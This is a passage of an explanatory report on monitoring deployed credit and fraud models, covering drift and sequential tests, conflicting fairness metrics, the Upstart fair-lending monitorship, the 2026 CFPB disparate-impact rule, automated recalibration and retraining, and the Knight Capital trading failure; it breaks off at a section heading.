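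A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied daily to 14 independent variables, gives at least one false alarm on about half of all days. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The correction is statistically sound, but Singh's evidence for how much it helps is unreliable. Singh credits it with substantially reducing false alarms, but the appendix tables show identical counts with and without it for every detector and batch size. Those counts are also far lower than an uncorrected test should give, so both sets may come from corrected tests. Singh also gives the corrected significance level as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is about 0.0036.

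A stricter threshold also delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026) reports tests of a monitor for clinical risk models that adds up small deviations until they cross a limit. In one set of six runs, the monitor found four of the simulated changes at each of three thresholds, but the average delay rose from 1.25 to 1.75 and then 5.25 monitoring periods as the threshold became stricter. Only the strictest threshold eliminated false alarms, but a faulty model would have kept scoring patients for about four times as long as with the loosest.

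### Tests for continuous checking

Checking every day creates a similar problem to checking many variables. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that testing a model's calibration daily at the 5% level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year. If the days are independent, 18 false alarms would be expected. Ordinary tests assume that the analyst chose the sample size in advance and looked at the data once.

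Sequential tests let the analyst check the data as often as they like. Many of them work like a series of bets against the model. Suppose the model gives each borrower in a group a 4% risk of default, and the bank worries that the real figure is 6%. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. Each time a borrower defaults, it multiplies the stake by 0.06/0.04, or 1.5. Each time one repays, it multiplies the stake by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.979. If the model is right, the stake doesn't grow on average, because 0.04 × 1.5 + 0.96 × 0.979 = 1. If the bank raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, Ville's inequality guarantees that a sound model has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering it, however long the monitoring lasts.

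If the real risk is 6%, the stake grows by about 0.45% per loan and takes roughly 660 loans to reach 20. A bank that makes 2,000 loans a month issues that many in about ten days. The test removes the problem of repeated looking, but the bank still has to wait to learn which of those borrowers defaulted.

*When Your Model Stops Working* applies this principle to calibration. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) applies it to harm, with a test that raises an alarm only when a chosen measure, such as the error rate, gets worse. The test can also be used when outcomes arrive late. If the bank had used it to track ranking, the shift in card utilisation would probably not have raised an alarm. Using it to track the quality of the probabilities might have caught the poor ones. Firms can also run sequential tests on inputs, which are available immediately,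 but these tests, like the PSI, cannot detect pure concept drift.

### Working out what went wrong

Once outcomes arrive, the bank has to decide whether to recalibrate the model or rebuild it. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, propose an audit with five layers. They fixed the thresholds and the rules for reading the results before they interpreted any, so they couldn't choose an explanation to suit the data. They then trained models on Lending Club loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016:

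| Layer | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Does the old model still rank borrowers well? | Yes, AUC was slightly higher than in 2013 |
| Comparison with a new model | Would a model trained on 2016 loans do much better? | No, AUC rose by only 0.008 to 0.016 |
| Calibration | Are the probabilities right, and does a uniform adjustment fix them? | They were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, and by 0.5 to 3 after the adjustment |
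| Variables | Has each variable's link with default changed? | Little to moderately |
| Planted faults | Would the audit have noticed a real change in these links? | Clearly only for the largest one, and only with one type of model |

The share of defaults rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, and most of the models' error came from estimates that were consistently too low. If the rise were spread evenly, it would multiply every applicant's odds of default by about 1.6. An applicant with an estimated risk of 6% would then have a true risk of about 9.5%, so a bank with an 8% cut-off would approve people it meant to decline, even though the model still ranked applicants as well as before. Recalibration would be the obvious first step, and rebuilding the model would gain little.

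Shoeibi and colleagues caution that some of the rise in defaults may reflect which loans had finished, because their data left out loans that were still running. The adjustment used the actual default rate for 2016, which a bank wouldn't have known at the time. The audit can't shorten the blind period because every layer of it needs outcomes.

Shoeibi and colleagues tested the audit by changing 1.5%, 4.6% and 9.2% of the 2016 outcomes according to a fixed rule. The audit clearly detected only the largest change, so they don't rule out smaller shifts in the real data. A bank could test its input monitors in the same way before launch, by deleting some records of missed payments or inflating some incomes and recording the smallest fault that triggers an alarm. It would then know how large a fault of each kind could go undetected.

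## Can automated monitoring keep a model fair?

Before a fairness module can raise an alarm about the loan model, someone has to decide which results ought to be equal across groups of applicants. There are many candidates, and Kurshan and colleagues warn that they may contradict each other. Three are common in credit:

- Demographic parity means that the bank approves the same share of each group.
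- Equalised odds means that the model flags the same share of future defaulters in each group, and also the same share of people who would repay.
- Calibration within groups means that the model's probabilities match observed default rates in each group separately.

### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and the bank declines everyone the model flags as too risky. 10% of group A and 20% of group B would default. In both groups, half of the flagged applicants would default, and the model misses 40% of defaulters.

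| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Repayers flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Share of repayers flagged (false-positive rate) | 6.7% | 15% |
| Approval rate | 88% | 76% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model catches the same share of defaulters. But someone in group B who would have repaid is more than twice as likely to be turned down. This follows from arithmetic. If p is the default rate, v the share of flagged people who default and m the share of defaulters missed, then:

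False-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the model never flags a repayer. A better algorithm can make every type of error rarer but can't remove the conflict. Full calibration is a stricter condition than equal reliability of flags because it applies at every level of estimated risk, and it also conflicts with equalised odds.

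Improving one metric therefore worsens another. If the bank lowered group B's false-positive rate to 6.7% and still caught 120 defaulters, 69% of flagged people in group B would default, compared with 50% in group A. To reach demographic parity by approving more of group B, the bank would have to accept 120 of the 240 people it now declines. If it couldn't tell which of the 240 would default, about 60 of the 120 it accepted would do so. Someone at the bank has to decide who should bear the errors, and the module can only apply that decision.

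### What the bank can measure

The bank can measure approval rates the same day, but it can't check calibration until it knows which borrowers repaid. To check equalised odds, it also needs to count wrongly declined applicants, like the 60 and 120 in the table, which it can't do without approving some applicants at random. A live monitor for the loan model will therefore mostly track approval rates, even if the bank prefers another metric.

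A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by that of a comparison group. In the example it is 76/88, or 0.86. Under a rule of thumb from US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), a law firm's final report on an online lending platform, recommends a stricter threshold of 0.90.

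Small groups make the ratio noisy. If 30 people from a minority apply each week and the bank approves 88% of every group in the long run, the ratio will still fall below 0.90 in about one week in 17. Relman Colfax therefore looked for gaps that were statistically significant as well as large.

### Guessing an applicant's race

US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race on a personal loan application, although mortgage lenders have to collect it. A monitor for personal loans must therefore infer race, usually from names and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the main rules on credit discrimination, has used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding for this.

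The method starts with census figures for a surname. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are white, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 0.43. If the applicant's neighbourhood contains three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, the odds triple to 1.29, and the estimated probability becomes 56%. A monitor might label everyone above 50% as Black.

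Wrong labels can hide a gap or exaggerate it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are Black and the bank approves 76% of them and 88% of the others, so the true ratio is 0.86. The software labels 200 people as Black, but 60 of them are not, and it misses 60 Black applicants. If these mistakes have nothing to do with creditworthiness, the measured ratio is 0.91, and the monitor does not flag that the true ratio is below the 0.90 threshold.

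But the software's mistakes are probably related to who gets approved, since addresses correlate with income. Suppose the bank approves 70% of the Black applicants whom the software labels correctly, 90% of those it misses, and 75% of the people it wrongly labels as Black. The true ratio is still 0.86, but the monitor now reports 0.80. These hypothetical figures show that a threshold set to two decimal places can be much more precise than the data behind it.

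Relman Colfax did not test for gaps affecting American Indian, Alaska Native or multiracial applicants because the estimates for those groups are too poor to use. The firm and the parties to the monitorship called for wider collection of self-reported data, as already happens with mortgages.

### Fairness when borrowers change

A model that passes a fairness test at launch can fail it later. John tracked this in lending data from 2015 to 2024, retraining an XGBoost model each year on data from all earlier years. The data appear to be simulated, since the paper refers to a "multi-year simulation" and simulated recessionary conditions.

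The gap between racial groups in the share of positive predictions ranged from about 0.01 to 0.03. The gap in true-positive rates, one of the two parts of equalised odds, ranged from 0.01 to 0.08. Both gaps changed most in 2020 and 2021, when unemployment in the data rose from roughly 5% to over 15% and the model relied more on employment. The racial mix of borrowers hardly changed, and AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66, so a bank that monitored only those two measures would have missed the change in fairness.

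The small gaps in positive predictions are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. John's models flagged very few people because they used a fixed cut-off of 50% when default rates were between 15% and 23%. Their low F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) suggest that they flagged fewer than one applicant in 20. With so few flags, the gap could hardly exceed a few percentage points. A lender with an 8% cut-off would decline many more people and could see much larger gaps.

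John then recalibrated the results by group, which cut the average gap by 0.026 and left AUC unchanged. That reduction is almost as large as the largest gap reported, so the two results are hard to reconcile. The unchanged AUC also doesn't show that the correction did no harm, because John describes adjusting the decision threshold for each group, which doesn't affect the ranking that AUC measures. Any harm would appear as more defaults or more wrongful refusals, which John doesn't report.

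### A different model for one group

Kurshan and colleagues proposed a similar correction in 2020. If monitoring finds that the main model is biased, the system could use a shadow model's output for the affected population segments.

Suppose the segment is Black applicants, and a white and a Black applicant have identical incomes, debts and payment records. The main model puts the white applicant's risk at 9%, and the shadow model puts the Black applicant's at 7%. With a cut-off of 8%, the bank declines the white applicant and approves the Black one because of race. If the system inferred race from surnames and addresses, those decided the outcome, and a Black applicant whom the system failed to identify as Black would get no benefit.

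Under US law, this is disparate treatment. According to Relman Colfax, a lender generally may not use a protected characteristic, or a close proxy for one, as a variable in a credit model. A close proxy is a variable that predicts default solely or largely because it tracks a protected characteristic. The ban applies even if the model harms no protected group. The same objection would apply to John's group-specific thresholds.

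The proposal is easier to defend if the segment is defined in financial terms. For example, the main model may do badly on people with short credit histories, many of them young or recent immigrants, and a second model built for short histories could serve all of them. The bank would have to show that the length of a credit history predicts default in its own right.

Special purpose credit programmes are an exception that lets lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups. Upstart, the platform that Relman Colfax monitored, proposed one that would offer lower rates based on an applicant's census tract. But a CFPB rule of April 2026 narrowed the exception by barring for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

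### One fairer model for everyone

The alternative is to look for a single model that narrows the gap and apply it to every applicant. Developers use data on race to compare candidate models, but the chosen model never receives that data. The legal basis is disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. Under this doctrine, a model's legality depends on whether it disproportionately harms a protected group, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need as well.

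Upstart's lending model is the best-documented test of this approach. The model uses information about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this penalised graduates of colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, but in December 2020 it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax test the model.

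Before testing began, Upstart had changed how it used the data. It grouped colleges by their graduates' average income and adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as the rest. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for those colleges, the model treated the college as 10% above the overall average. This correction depended on the college's racial make-up rather than the applicant's own race.

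The monitor found no evidence that individual variables acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. However, its method examined only the input variables, so it could miss a proxy for race that a machine-learning model creates by combining two variables that are not proxies on their own.

Relman Colfax found that Upstart's model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. It stressed that this did not prove a violation, because the comparison did not account for creditworthiness. The finding led to a search for alternative models, using different combinations of variables and model settings, which produced one that would have reduced the gap. That model was practically indistinguishable from Upstart's own at predicting default, but Upstart also needed to predict early repayment.

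Upstart never adopted the alternative model, partly because the company had updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor had to recommend a testing method instead of a particular model. This delay supports the case for automation, since a test that runs with each update can't fall behind in the same way. Upstart eventually began testing for disparate impact before every update. A 2020 CFPB letter had also required Upstart to notify the agency before significantly changing its model, and Upstart later asked the CFPB to end the arrangement so that it could change its models.

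The two sides never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Suppose the current model scores 0.700 for accuracy, give or take 0.010, and the alternative scores 0.694. The monitor would accept the alternative because its score falls within the current model's range of uncertainty. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the models directly. Both models are tested on the same easy and hard cases, so the difference is less uncertain than either score. It might be 0.006, give or take 0.002, which would make the alternative clearly less accurate.

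Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell whether one model is less accurate. But as Relman Colfax reply, a real difference can be too small to matter, and a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, because developers optimised the current one for accuracy. The monitor's own standard also has a weakness, because its result depends on the amount of test data. With four times as much data, the uncertainty would shrink to about 0.005 and the same alternative would fail.

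A lender can avoid both problems by setting a tolerance in advance. Relman Colfax describes lenders that do this, for instance by accepting the same 5% drop in performance that they would tolerate before rebuilding a model. The firm adds that a lender can't plausibly call a drop unacceptable if it ignores equal drops in its routine monitoring. A bank's drift thresholds could therefore become evidence in a discrimination case.

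Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. But it planned to reserve its newest search technique for reducing gaps for cases where the ratio fell below 0.80, citing operational costs. At a ratio of 0.86, as in the earlier example, Upstart would use the older technique. The monitor did not verify how well the newest technique worked.

### What US law now requires

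For personal loans, the main federal reason to run such searches is gone, at least for now. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and from 1977 its implementing rule, Regulation B, recognised disparate impact. The CFPB reversed this in April 2026 with *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which states that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The change took effect on 21 July 2026.

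The CFPB argues mainly from the text of ECOA, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but contains no wording about effects. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The agency also worried that fear of liability pushes lenders to consider race when they design their policies.

Opponents, who wrote most of the roughly 64,500 comments, pointed to a 1976 Senate report saying that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also noted that the section of the Fair Housing Act covering home loans has no wording about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained this point and that ECOA, unlike the Fair Housing Act, has no neighbouring section with such wording. The Supreme Court has never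 decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

Two lawsuits are under way. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the CFPB's revised ECOA rule, and its plaintiffs include BLDS, a firm that worked on the Upstart monitorship. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second case on 29 October 2026.

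If a court overturns the rule, lenders that relied on it may still have some protection for past loans. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* describes a clause in the act that shields anything a lender does in good faith under an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. But a bank that had stopped testing would still need to check every model in use once the old standard returned.

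Disparate treatment remains illegal. Hinshaw's *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* quotes the new official comment, which the agency adopted as proposed. The comment still forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristics. Because this includes advantages, it could prohibit corrections like Upstart's adjustment for colleges. Searching for one fairer model looks safer because every applicant gets the same model, but an opponent could argue that the bank chose it for its racial effects.

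### States and insurers

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and some state laws allow them over other loans. A bank may therefore still need its fairness module.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, and that it scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The settlement required Earnest to set up regular fair-lending tests and internal controls for its models. A module that tracked approval rates could have flagged a gap between groups, but someone would still have had to trace it to the college variable and decide whether to remove that variable.

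ECOA covers credit, so the CFPB's change does not alter the rules for insurers. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or algorithms based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race or other protected characteristics. The state's governance requirements took effect for life insurers in 2023 and for car and health insurers in 2025. A 2023 draft testing rule would have had life insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and then compare approval rates and premiums. Insurers testing this way would face the same labelling errors as banks, and because premiums vary from person to person, those errors could distort the measured price gaps as well as the approval rates.

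## When should the system correct, replace or stop a model by itself?

A drift or fairness alarm changes nothing until a person or a program acts on it. Kurshan and colleagues noted in 2020 that financial firms had largely avoided managing models while they run. A bank that wants its system to respond automatically has seven main options, listed here roughly from the smallest change to the largest:

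| Action | Trigger | What it can fix | What it can break | Can the bank reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert staff | A metric crosses its threshold | Nothing directly | Staff attention, if alarms are frequent | Yes |
| Send cases to staff | Unusual or incomplete applications | Errors in individual cases | Speed and consistency | Yes |
| Tighten limits | Early signs of losses, cause unknown | The size of the losses | Access for good customers, and data on how they would have repaid | Yes |
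| Recalibrate | Enough outcomes to show that estimates are too high or too low | The level of the estimates | Estimates that were right, if the error was temporary | Yes |
| Switch to a challenger or simple fallback | A broken input or a clear failure of the main model | Faults that only the main model has | Accuracy, if the substitute is weaker or out of date | Yes, if the old model is intact |
| Retrain | Outcomes that show a lasting loss of ranking ability | Outdated patterns | Any decision or explanation | Yes, if the bank kept the old version |
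| Stop | A severe or fast-growing fault with no safe substitute | Further harm from the model | Service to customers | Yes |

The last column covers only the system itself. The bank can restore an old setting in minutes, but an applicant it wrongly refused may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher price, and a five-year loan to someone who can't repay stays on the bank's books.

### Acting without changing the model

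Alerts take little work, but someone has to read them. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that chooses among these responses. Each alert carries 5% of the penalty for a retraining, so that endless alerts count against the system. The system sends an alert when it detects signs of drift but has too few outcomes to retrain safely. With a one-year default model, it would have too few outcomes most of the time.

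Sending cases to staff works when a fault affects a small share of applications. Suppose the loan system receives 1,000 applications a week and a loan officer can assess 25 a day. One officer can handle the affected cases if the fault reaches 10% of applications, but the bank needs eight officers if it reaches all of them.

Tightening a lending limit is quick and doesn't require knowing what caused the problem. If early missed payments rise, the system could lower the maximum estimated default risk it accepts from 8% to 5.4%. But the bank then stops lending to people whose estimated risk is between those figures, so it never learns whether they would have repaid or whether the tighter limit was necessary. An automatic limit should therefore expire on a set date unless someone renews it.

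### Recalibrating the loan model

Suppose the loan model predicted that 4% of borrowers would default and 6% did. The predicted odds were 0.04/0.96, or 0.0417, and the observed odds were 0.06/0.94, or 0.0638, which is 1.53 times as high. The natural logarithm of 1.53 is about 0.43. The simplest recalibration adds 0.43 to every applicant's log-odds, which multiplies everyone's odds by 1.53:

| Estimate before | 3% | 5.4% | 7% | 10% |
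|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate after | 4.5% | 8.0% | 10.3% | 14.5% |

The 0.43 shift is slightly too small if applicants differ in risk, so software would search for the exact value that brings the average to 6%.

For approvals, recalibration has the same effect as lowering the cut-off to 5.4%, because an old estimate of 5.4% now becomes 8%. Recalibration also affects interest rates and reserves if the bank uses the probabilities to set them.

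Neither change affects the ranking. Suppose rents have risen, and a tenant whom the model puts at 5% now has a true risk of 10%, while a homeowner whom it puts at 6% still has a true risk of 6%. Before recalibration, the bank approves both and is wrong only about the tenant. Recalibration raises the tenant's estimate to 7.5% and the homeowner's to 8.9%, so the bank still wrongly approves the tenant and now wrongly declines the homeowner. A system should therefore check the ranking before it recalibrates.

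It also needs enough outcomes. If the 6% comes from 500 loans, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 8%, and the model may need no correction. With 2,000 loans, the range narrows to between 5% and 7%.

Late outcomes can also make the system correct the same error twice. Suppose it adds 0.43 in January. In February another batch of loans reaches the end of its first year, and the estimates the bank recorded when it made those loans were also too low. If the system compares outcomes with the recorded estimates, it will add another 0.43, and the applicant who started at 10% will move to 20.7%. To avoid this, the system has to rescore the old loans with the corrected model before comparing the estimates with outcomes.

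Even a sound correction can make predictions worse if conditions then reverse. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports on three models that predict clicks on advertisements. From one starting date, all three predicted too few clicks on the first two days and too many on the fourth, so a correction based on the first two days would have made the fourth day's predictions worse. From a second starting date, the models showed no shared reversal, so a bank can't count on errors cancelling out either.

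If default rates alternated between 4% and 6% each year, a system that always adjusted to last year's rate would be wrong by two percentage points every year, while a model left at 5% would be wrong by only one. Two simple protections are to correct only part of the gap each time and to cap the total change the system may make without a person's approval. The cap matters because small corrections add up. ESMA (2026), the EU's securities markets regulator, warns trading firms in a non-binding briefing that a series of minor recalibrations can become a material change that nobody has tested.

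### Switching to another model

Switching to a fallback model makes most sense when the main model has lost an input it depends on, as when the credit bureau stopped recording short payment delays. The system can detect a broken feed without waiting for outcomes. The fallback avoids the fault only if it doesn't use that feed, which rules out a challenger trained on the same bureau data.

A bank should validate the fallback in advance and keep running it in the background, because otherwise it may find out during an emergency that the fallback has drifted too. Switching also changes individual decisions, because two equally accurate models can disagree about many applicants. Some people will get a different answer only because they applied after the switch. If the system switches back and forth whenever a metric crosses a threshold, the answers will keep changing. A common engineering solution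 is to set a stricter threshold for returning to the main model than for leaving it, or to require a person to approve the return.

### Static, recalibrated and retrained models

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared these responses on 1.35 million consumer loans. They trained XGBoost on loans made before 2010 and tested four policies on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. The figures are averages over the nine years, except for the cost, which is the total:

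| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Act only when triggered | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

Volatility is the average year-to-year change in AUC and calibration error combined. Each recalibration adds 1 to the cost, and each retraining adds 5.

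Yearly retraining gave the best ranking by far, raising AUC by 0.053. In the Lending Club comparison described earlier, choosing XGBoost over logistic regression added only about 0.003. Part of the gain from retraining may come from the weakness of the original model, which was trained only on loans made between mid-2007 and 2009, during the financial crisis.

Rahman and Tabassum recalibrated their model using the previous year's outcomes, which cut the calibration error by about a quarter but did not improve the ranking. Shoeibi and colleagues removed far more of the error on similar loans, but they used outcomes from the same year they were correcting. The studies differ in other ways too, but much of the gap is probably because a correction based on last year's outcomes quickly goes out of date.

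Yearly recalibration also made the model less steady. Rahman and Tabassum attribute this to their method, isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve to the outcomes and can fit patterns peculiar to a single year. A simple shift like the 0.43 is less able to do that. The result is tentative, because nine years are too few to distinguish the policies statistically.

Their triggered policy works in steps. If drift in the inputs is low, it does nothing. If drift is moderate, it recalibrates the model, but only if the calibration error has passed a threshold. If drift is severe, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if ranking or calibration has become poor. Over nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice. (At the stated prices that costs 7, so the reported 12 may include the initial training.)

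The policy captured more than half of the gain in ranking for about a quarter of the cost of yearly retraining, but there are several reasons for caution:

- Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it, and a bank would have to choose them in advance.
- They assumed that the bank knows each year's outcomes when the year ends.
- The rule retrains after any severe drift, even if the model still works well, so a large but harmless shift could trigger it.
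- A variant with one recalibration instead of two had the same AUC to three decimal places and a smaller calibration error, 2.6 points instead of 3.2. They preferred the version with two because it was steadier. A lender with a fixed cut-off would probably want the more accurate probabilities.

Retraining helped less with fraud detection. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) used an isolation forest, which flags transactions that are easy to separate from the rest and is trained without labels showing which ones were fraudulent. Over four successive periods, the original model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher, but their scores also fell.

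Even that advantage is probably overstated. Ozechi trained one model on each of the four periods and tested every model on all four. The best score in the first period came from the model trained on the third, and a bank couldn't have had that model at the time.

Ozechi also found that explanations made for the original model described the retrained models less faithfully than new explanations did. If a bank retrains its loan model overnight, it can't keep using the old model's explanations in its letters to declined applicants.

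### When to retrain

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining a model when a drift detector raises an alarm with retraining on a regular schedule or when the error rate crosses a threshold. It used 3,933 simulated runs on artificial data, network attacks and Lending Club loans, and each system had a fixed budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings.

For models that stay frozen between retrainings, retraining on a schedule worked better than the two triggered policies when the change was sudden or gradual. On the artificial data, it led by 8.6 points of accuracy after a sudden change and by 9.8 to 16 points after a gradual one. The error threshold used up most of its budget on random noise before anything had changed, and the drift detector missed gradual change. The triggered policies did better than the schedule only when old conditions kept coming back.

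The drift detector was even harder to tune on fraud data. Dasari tried a public set of card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. In 51 of 54 set-ups, the detector used up its whole budget on false alarms before the point where Dasari was looking for a change. With so few frauds, the error rate varies too much to serve as a trigger.

Delay also makes retraining less frequent. The old model stays in use while the new one is prepared, and Dasari doesn't let a second retraining start until the first is finished. If a bank plans to retrain every 12 months but each new model takes 14 months to get through review, it misses every other start date and retrains only every 24 months.

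A linear model that adjusted itself slightly after every case did about as well with no retraining as with any of the three policies. Such adjustments might remove the need to decide when to retrain if outcomes arrive immediately after each prediction, as they did in Dasari's system. A lender waits a year for outcomes, so the adjustments would always be at least a year behind.

### What a retrained model can learn by mistake

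A loan model that retrains itself learns only from people the bank approved. Suppose the bank usually declines applicants with two missed payments, but loan officers approve 100 of them each year because they have large savings, which the model's data doesn't include. Only 3% of these borrowers default. The retrained model then treats two missed payments as nearly harmless and approves 1,000 ordinary applicants with the same record. It predicts 30 defaults, but if the true rate in that group is 15%, there will be 150 defaults, and the bank won't discover the error until a year later.

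Errors can last longer when a model overestimates risk than when it underestimates it. If a model overestimates the risk of lending to self-employed people and declines them all, its next training set will contain no self-employed borrowers whose repayments could show the error. Approving some of these applicants at random would reveal it.

Fraudsters can also manipulate the training data. If they know that a payment system retrains every week, they can make hundreds of small purchases at a shop they control, using their own accounts. Nobody disputes the payments, so the system labels them as genuine and starts to rate payments at the shop as low risk. The fraudsters then run stolen cards through it. A bank can reduce this risk by limiting how much any one shop or group of new accounts contributes to the training data, and by testing each new model on old frauds that investigators have confirmed.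 It can also wait until the dispute period has passed before training on a payment, but then the model adapts more slowly to real changes.

A broken data feed can look like drift, and a model retrained on the bad data learns its errors. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore let their system retrain a model only if a drift alarm has gone off, enough recent outcomes are available and accuracy has measurably fallen. The new model then handles a small share of cases in a two-stage trial, and the system restores the old model if the new one does worse. If corrupted data caused the failure, the system blocks further retraining until the data recover or a long waiting period ends.

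Sadeghian and colleagues got mixed results when they compared their system with six other policies on 13 streams of data, scoring each policy by its correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. Before any real change occurred, their system retrained only an eighth to a third as often as a policy that retrained at every drift alarm. Contrary to their expectations, however, it sometimes did meaningfully worse than simpler policies. When retraining lowered the score by no more than a single wrong prediction would, removing the trial stage improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. On the stream designed to test corrupted data, the system restored its old model but scored below policies that simply retrained.

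When retraining cost more, the system beat all three common policies (retraining at every alarm, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing) on four data streams, but only within a limited range of costs. Banks are closer to this case because each new credit model needs validation. The score also understates the damage a bad credit model does, because it counts every wrong prediction equally. For the loan model, though, a live trial would take a year to produce outcomes.

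It therefore seems reasonable to let the system train and test a new loan model by itself but have a person approve its release. Waiting a few days for approval adds little delay to a process that already depends on year-old outcomes.

### Trading, where automatic limits are law

Regulators already require automatic controls in securities trading, because a faulty program can lose a large sum before anyone reads an alert. Under the US market access rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), brokers that trade directly on an exchange must have controls designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also be designed to reject apparent duplicates and orders of an abnormal price or size. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule requires these checks before an order reaches the market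 but doesn't mention a kill switch.

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, showed what can happen without such limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, described the events of 1 August 2012 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. According to the order, a technician had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old setting, which switched that program on.

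The program was supposed to split a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had filled the total. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that kept count and never retested the program, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold $3.15 billion of others it didn't own, and lost over $460 million.

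Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, and at an even pace the trades would have passed it in about a second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent orders. Its monitoring screen didn't raise alarms or display the limits, so staff had to know them by heart. Before the market opened, another system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

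Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but this switched on the old program there too. They had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Returning to the previous version is often the safest response to a failed update, but only if someone has checked that it still works.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first case it had brought under the market access rule.

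The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires several controls for firms that trade by algorithm:

- Limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages, apply before an order reaches the market.
- If a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
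- The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both watch trading as it happens, and alerts must appear within five seconds.
- The firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.
- It must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and must test these arrangements every year.

The kill function alone would have done little for Knight, because millions of orders had already gone through. The limit on repetition comes closer to addressing what went wrong. ESMA's briefing also recommends that firms compare the running total of the small orders with the size of the original one, a check that fits Knight's fault exactly.

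The briefing also separates hard blocks from soft ones. A soft block warns traders who are approaching a limit, and they can dismiss the warning. Traders can't override a hard block, and changing one requires a review that involves the risk and compliance teams.

### What carries over to lending and insurance

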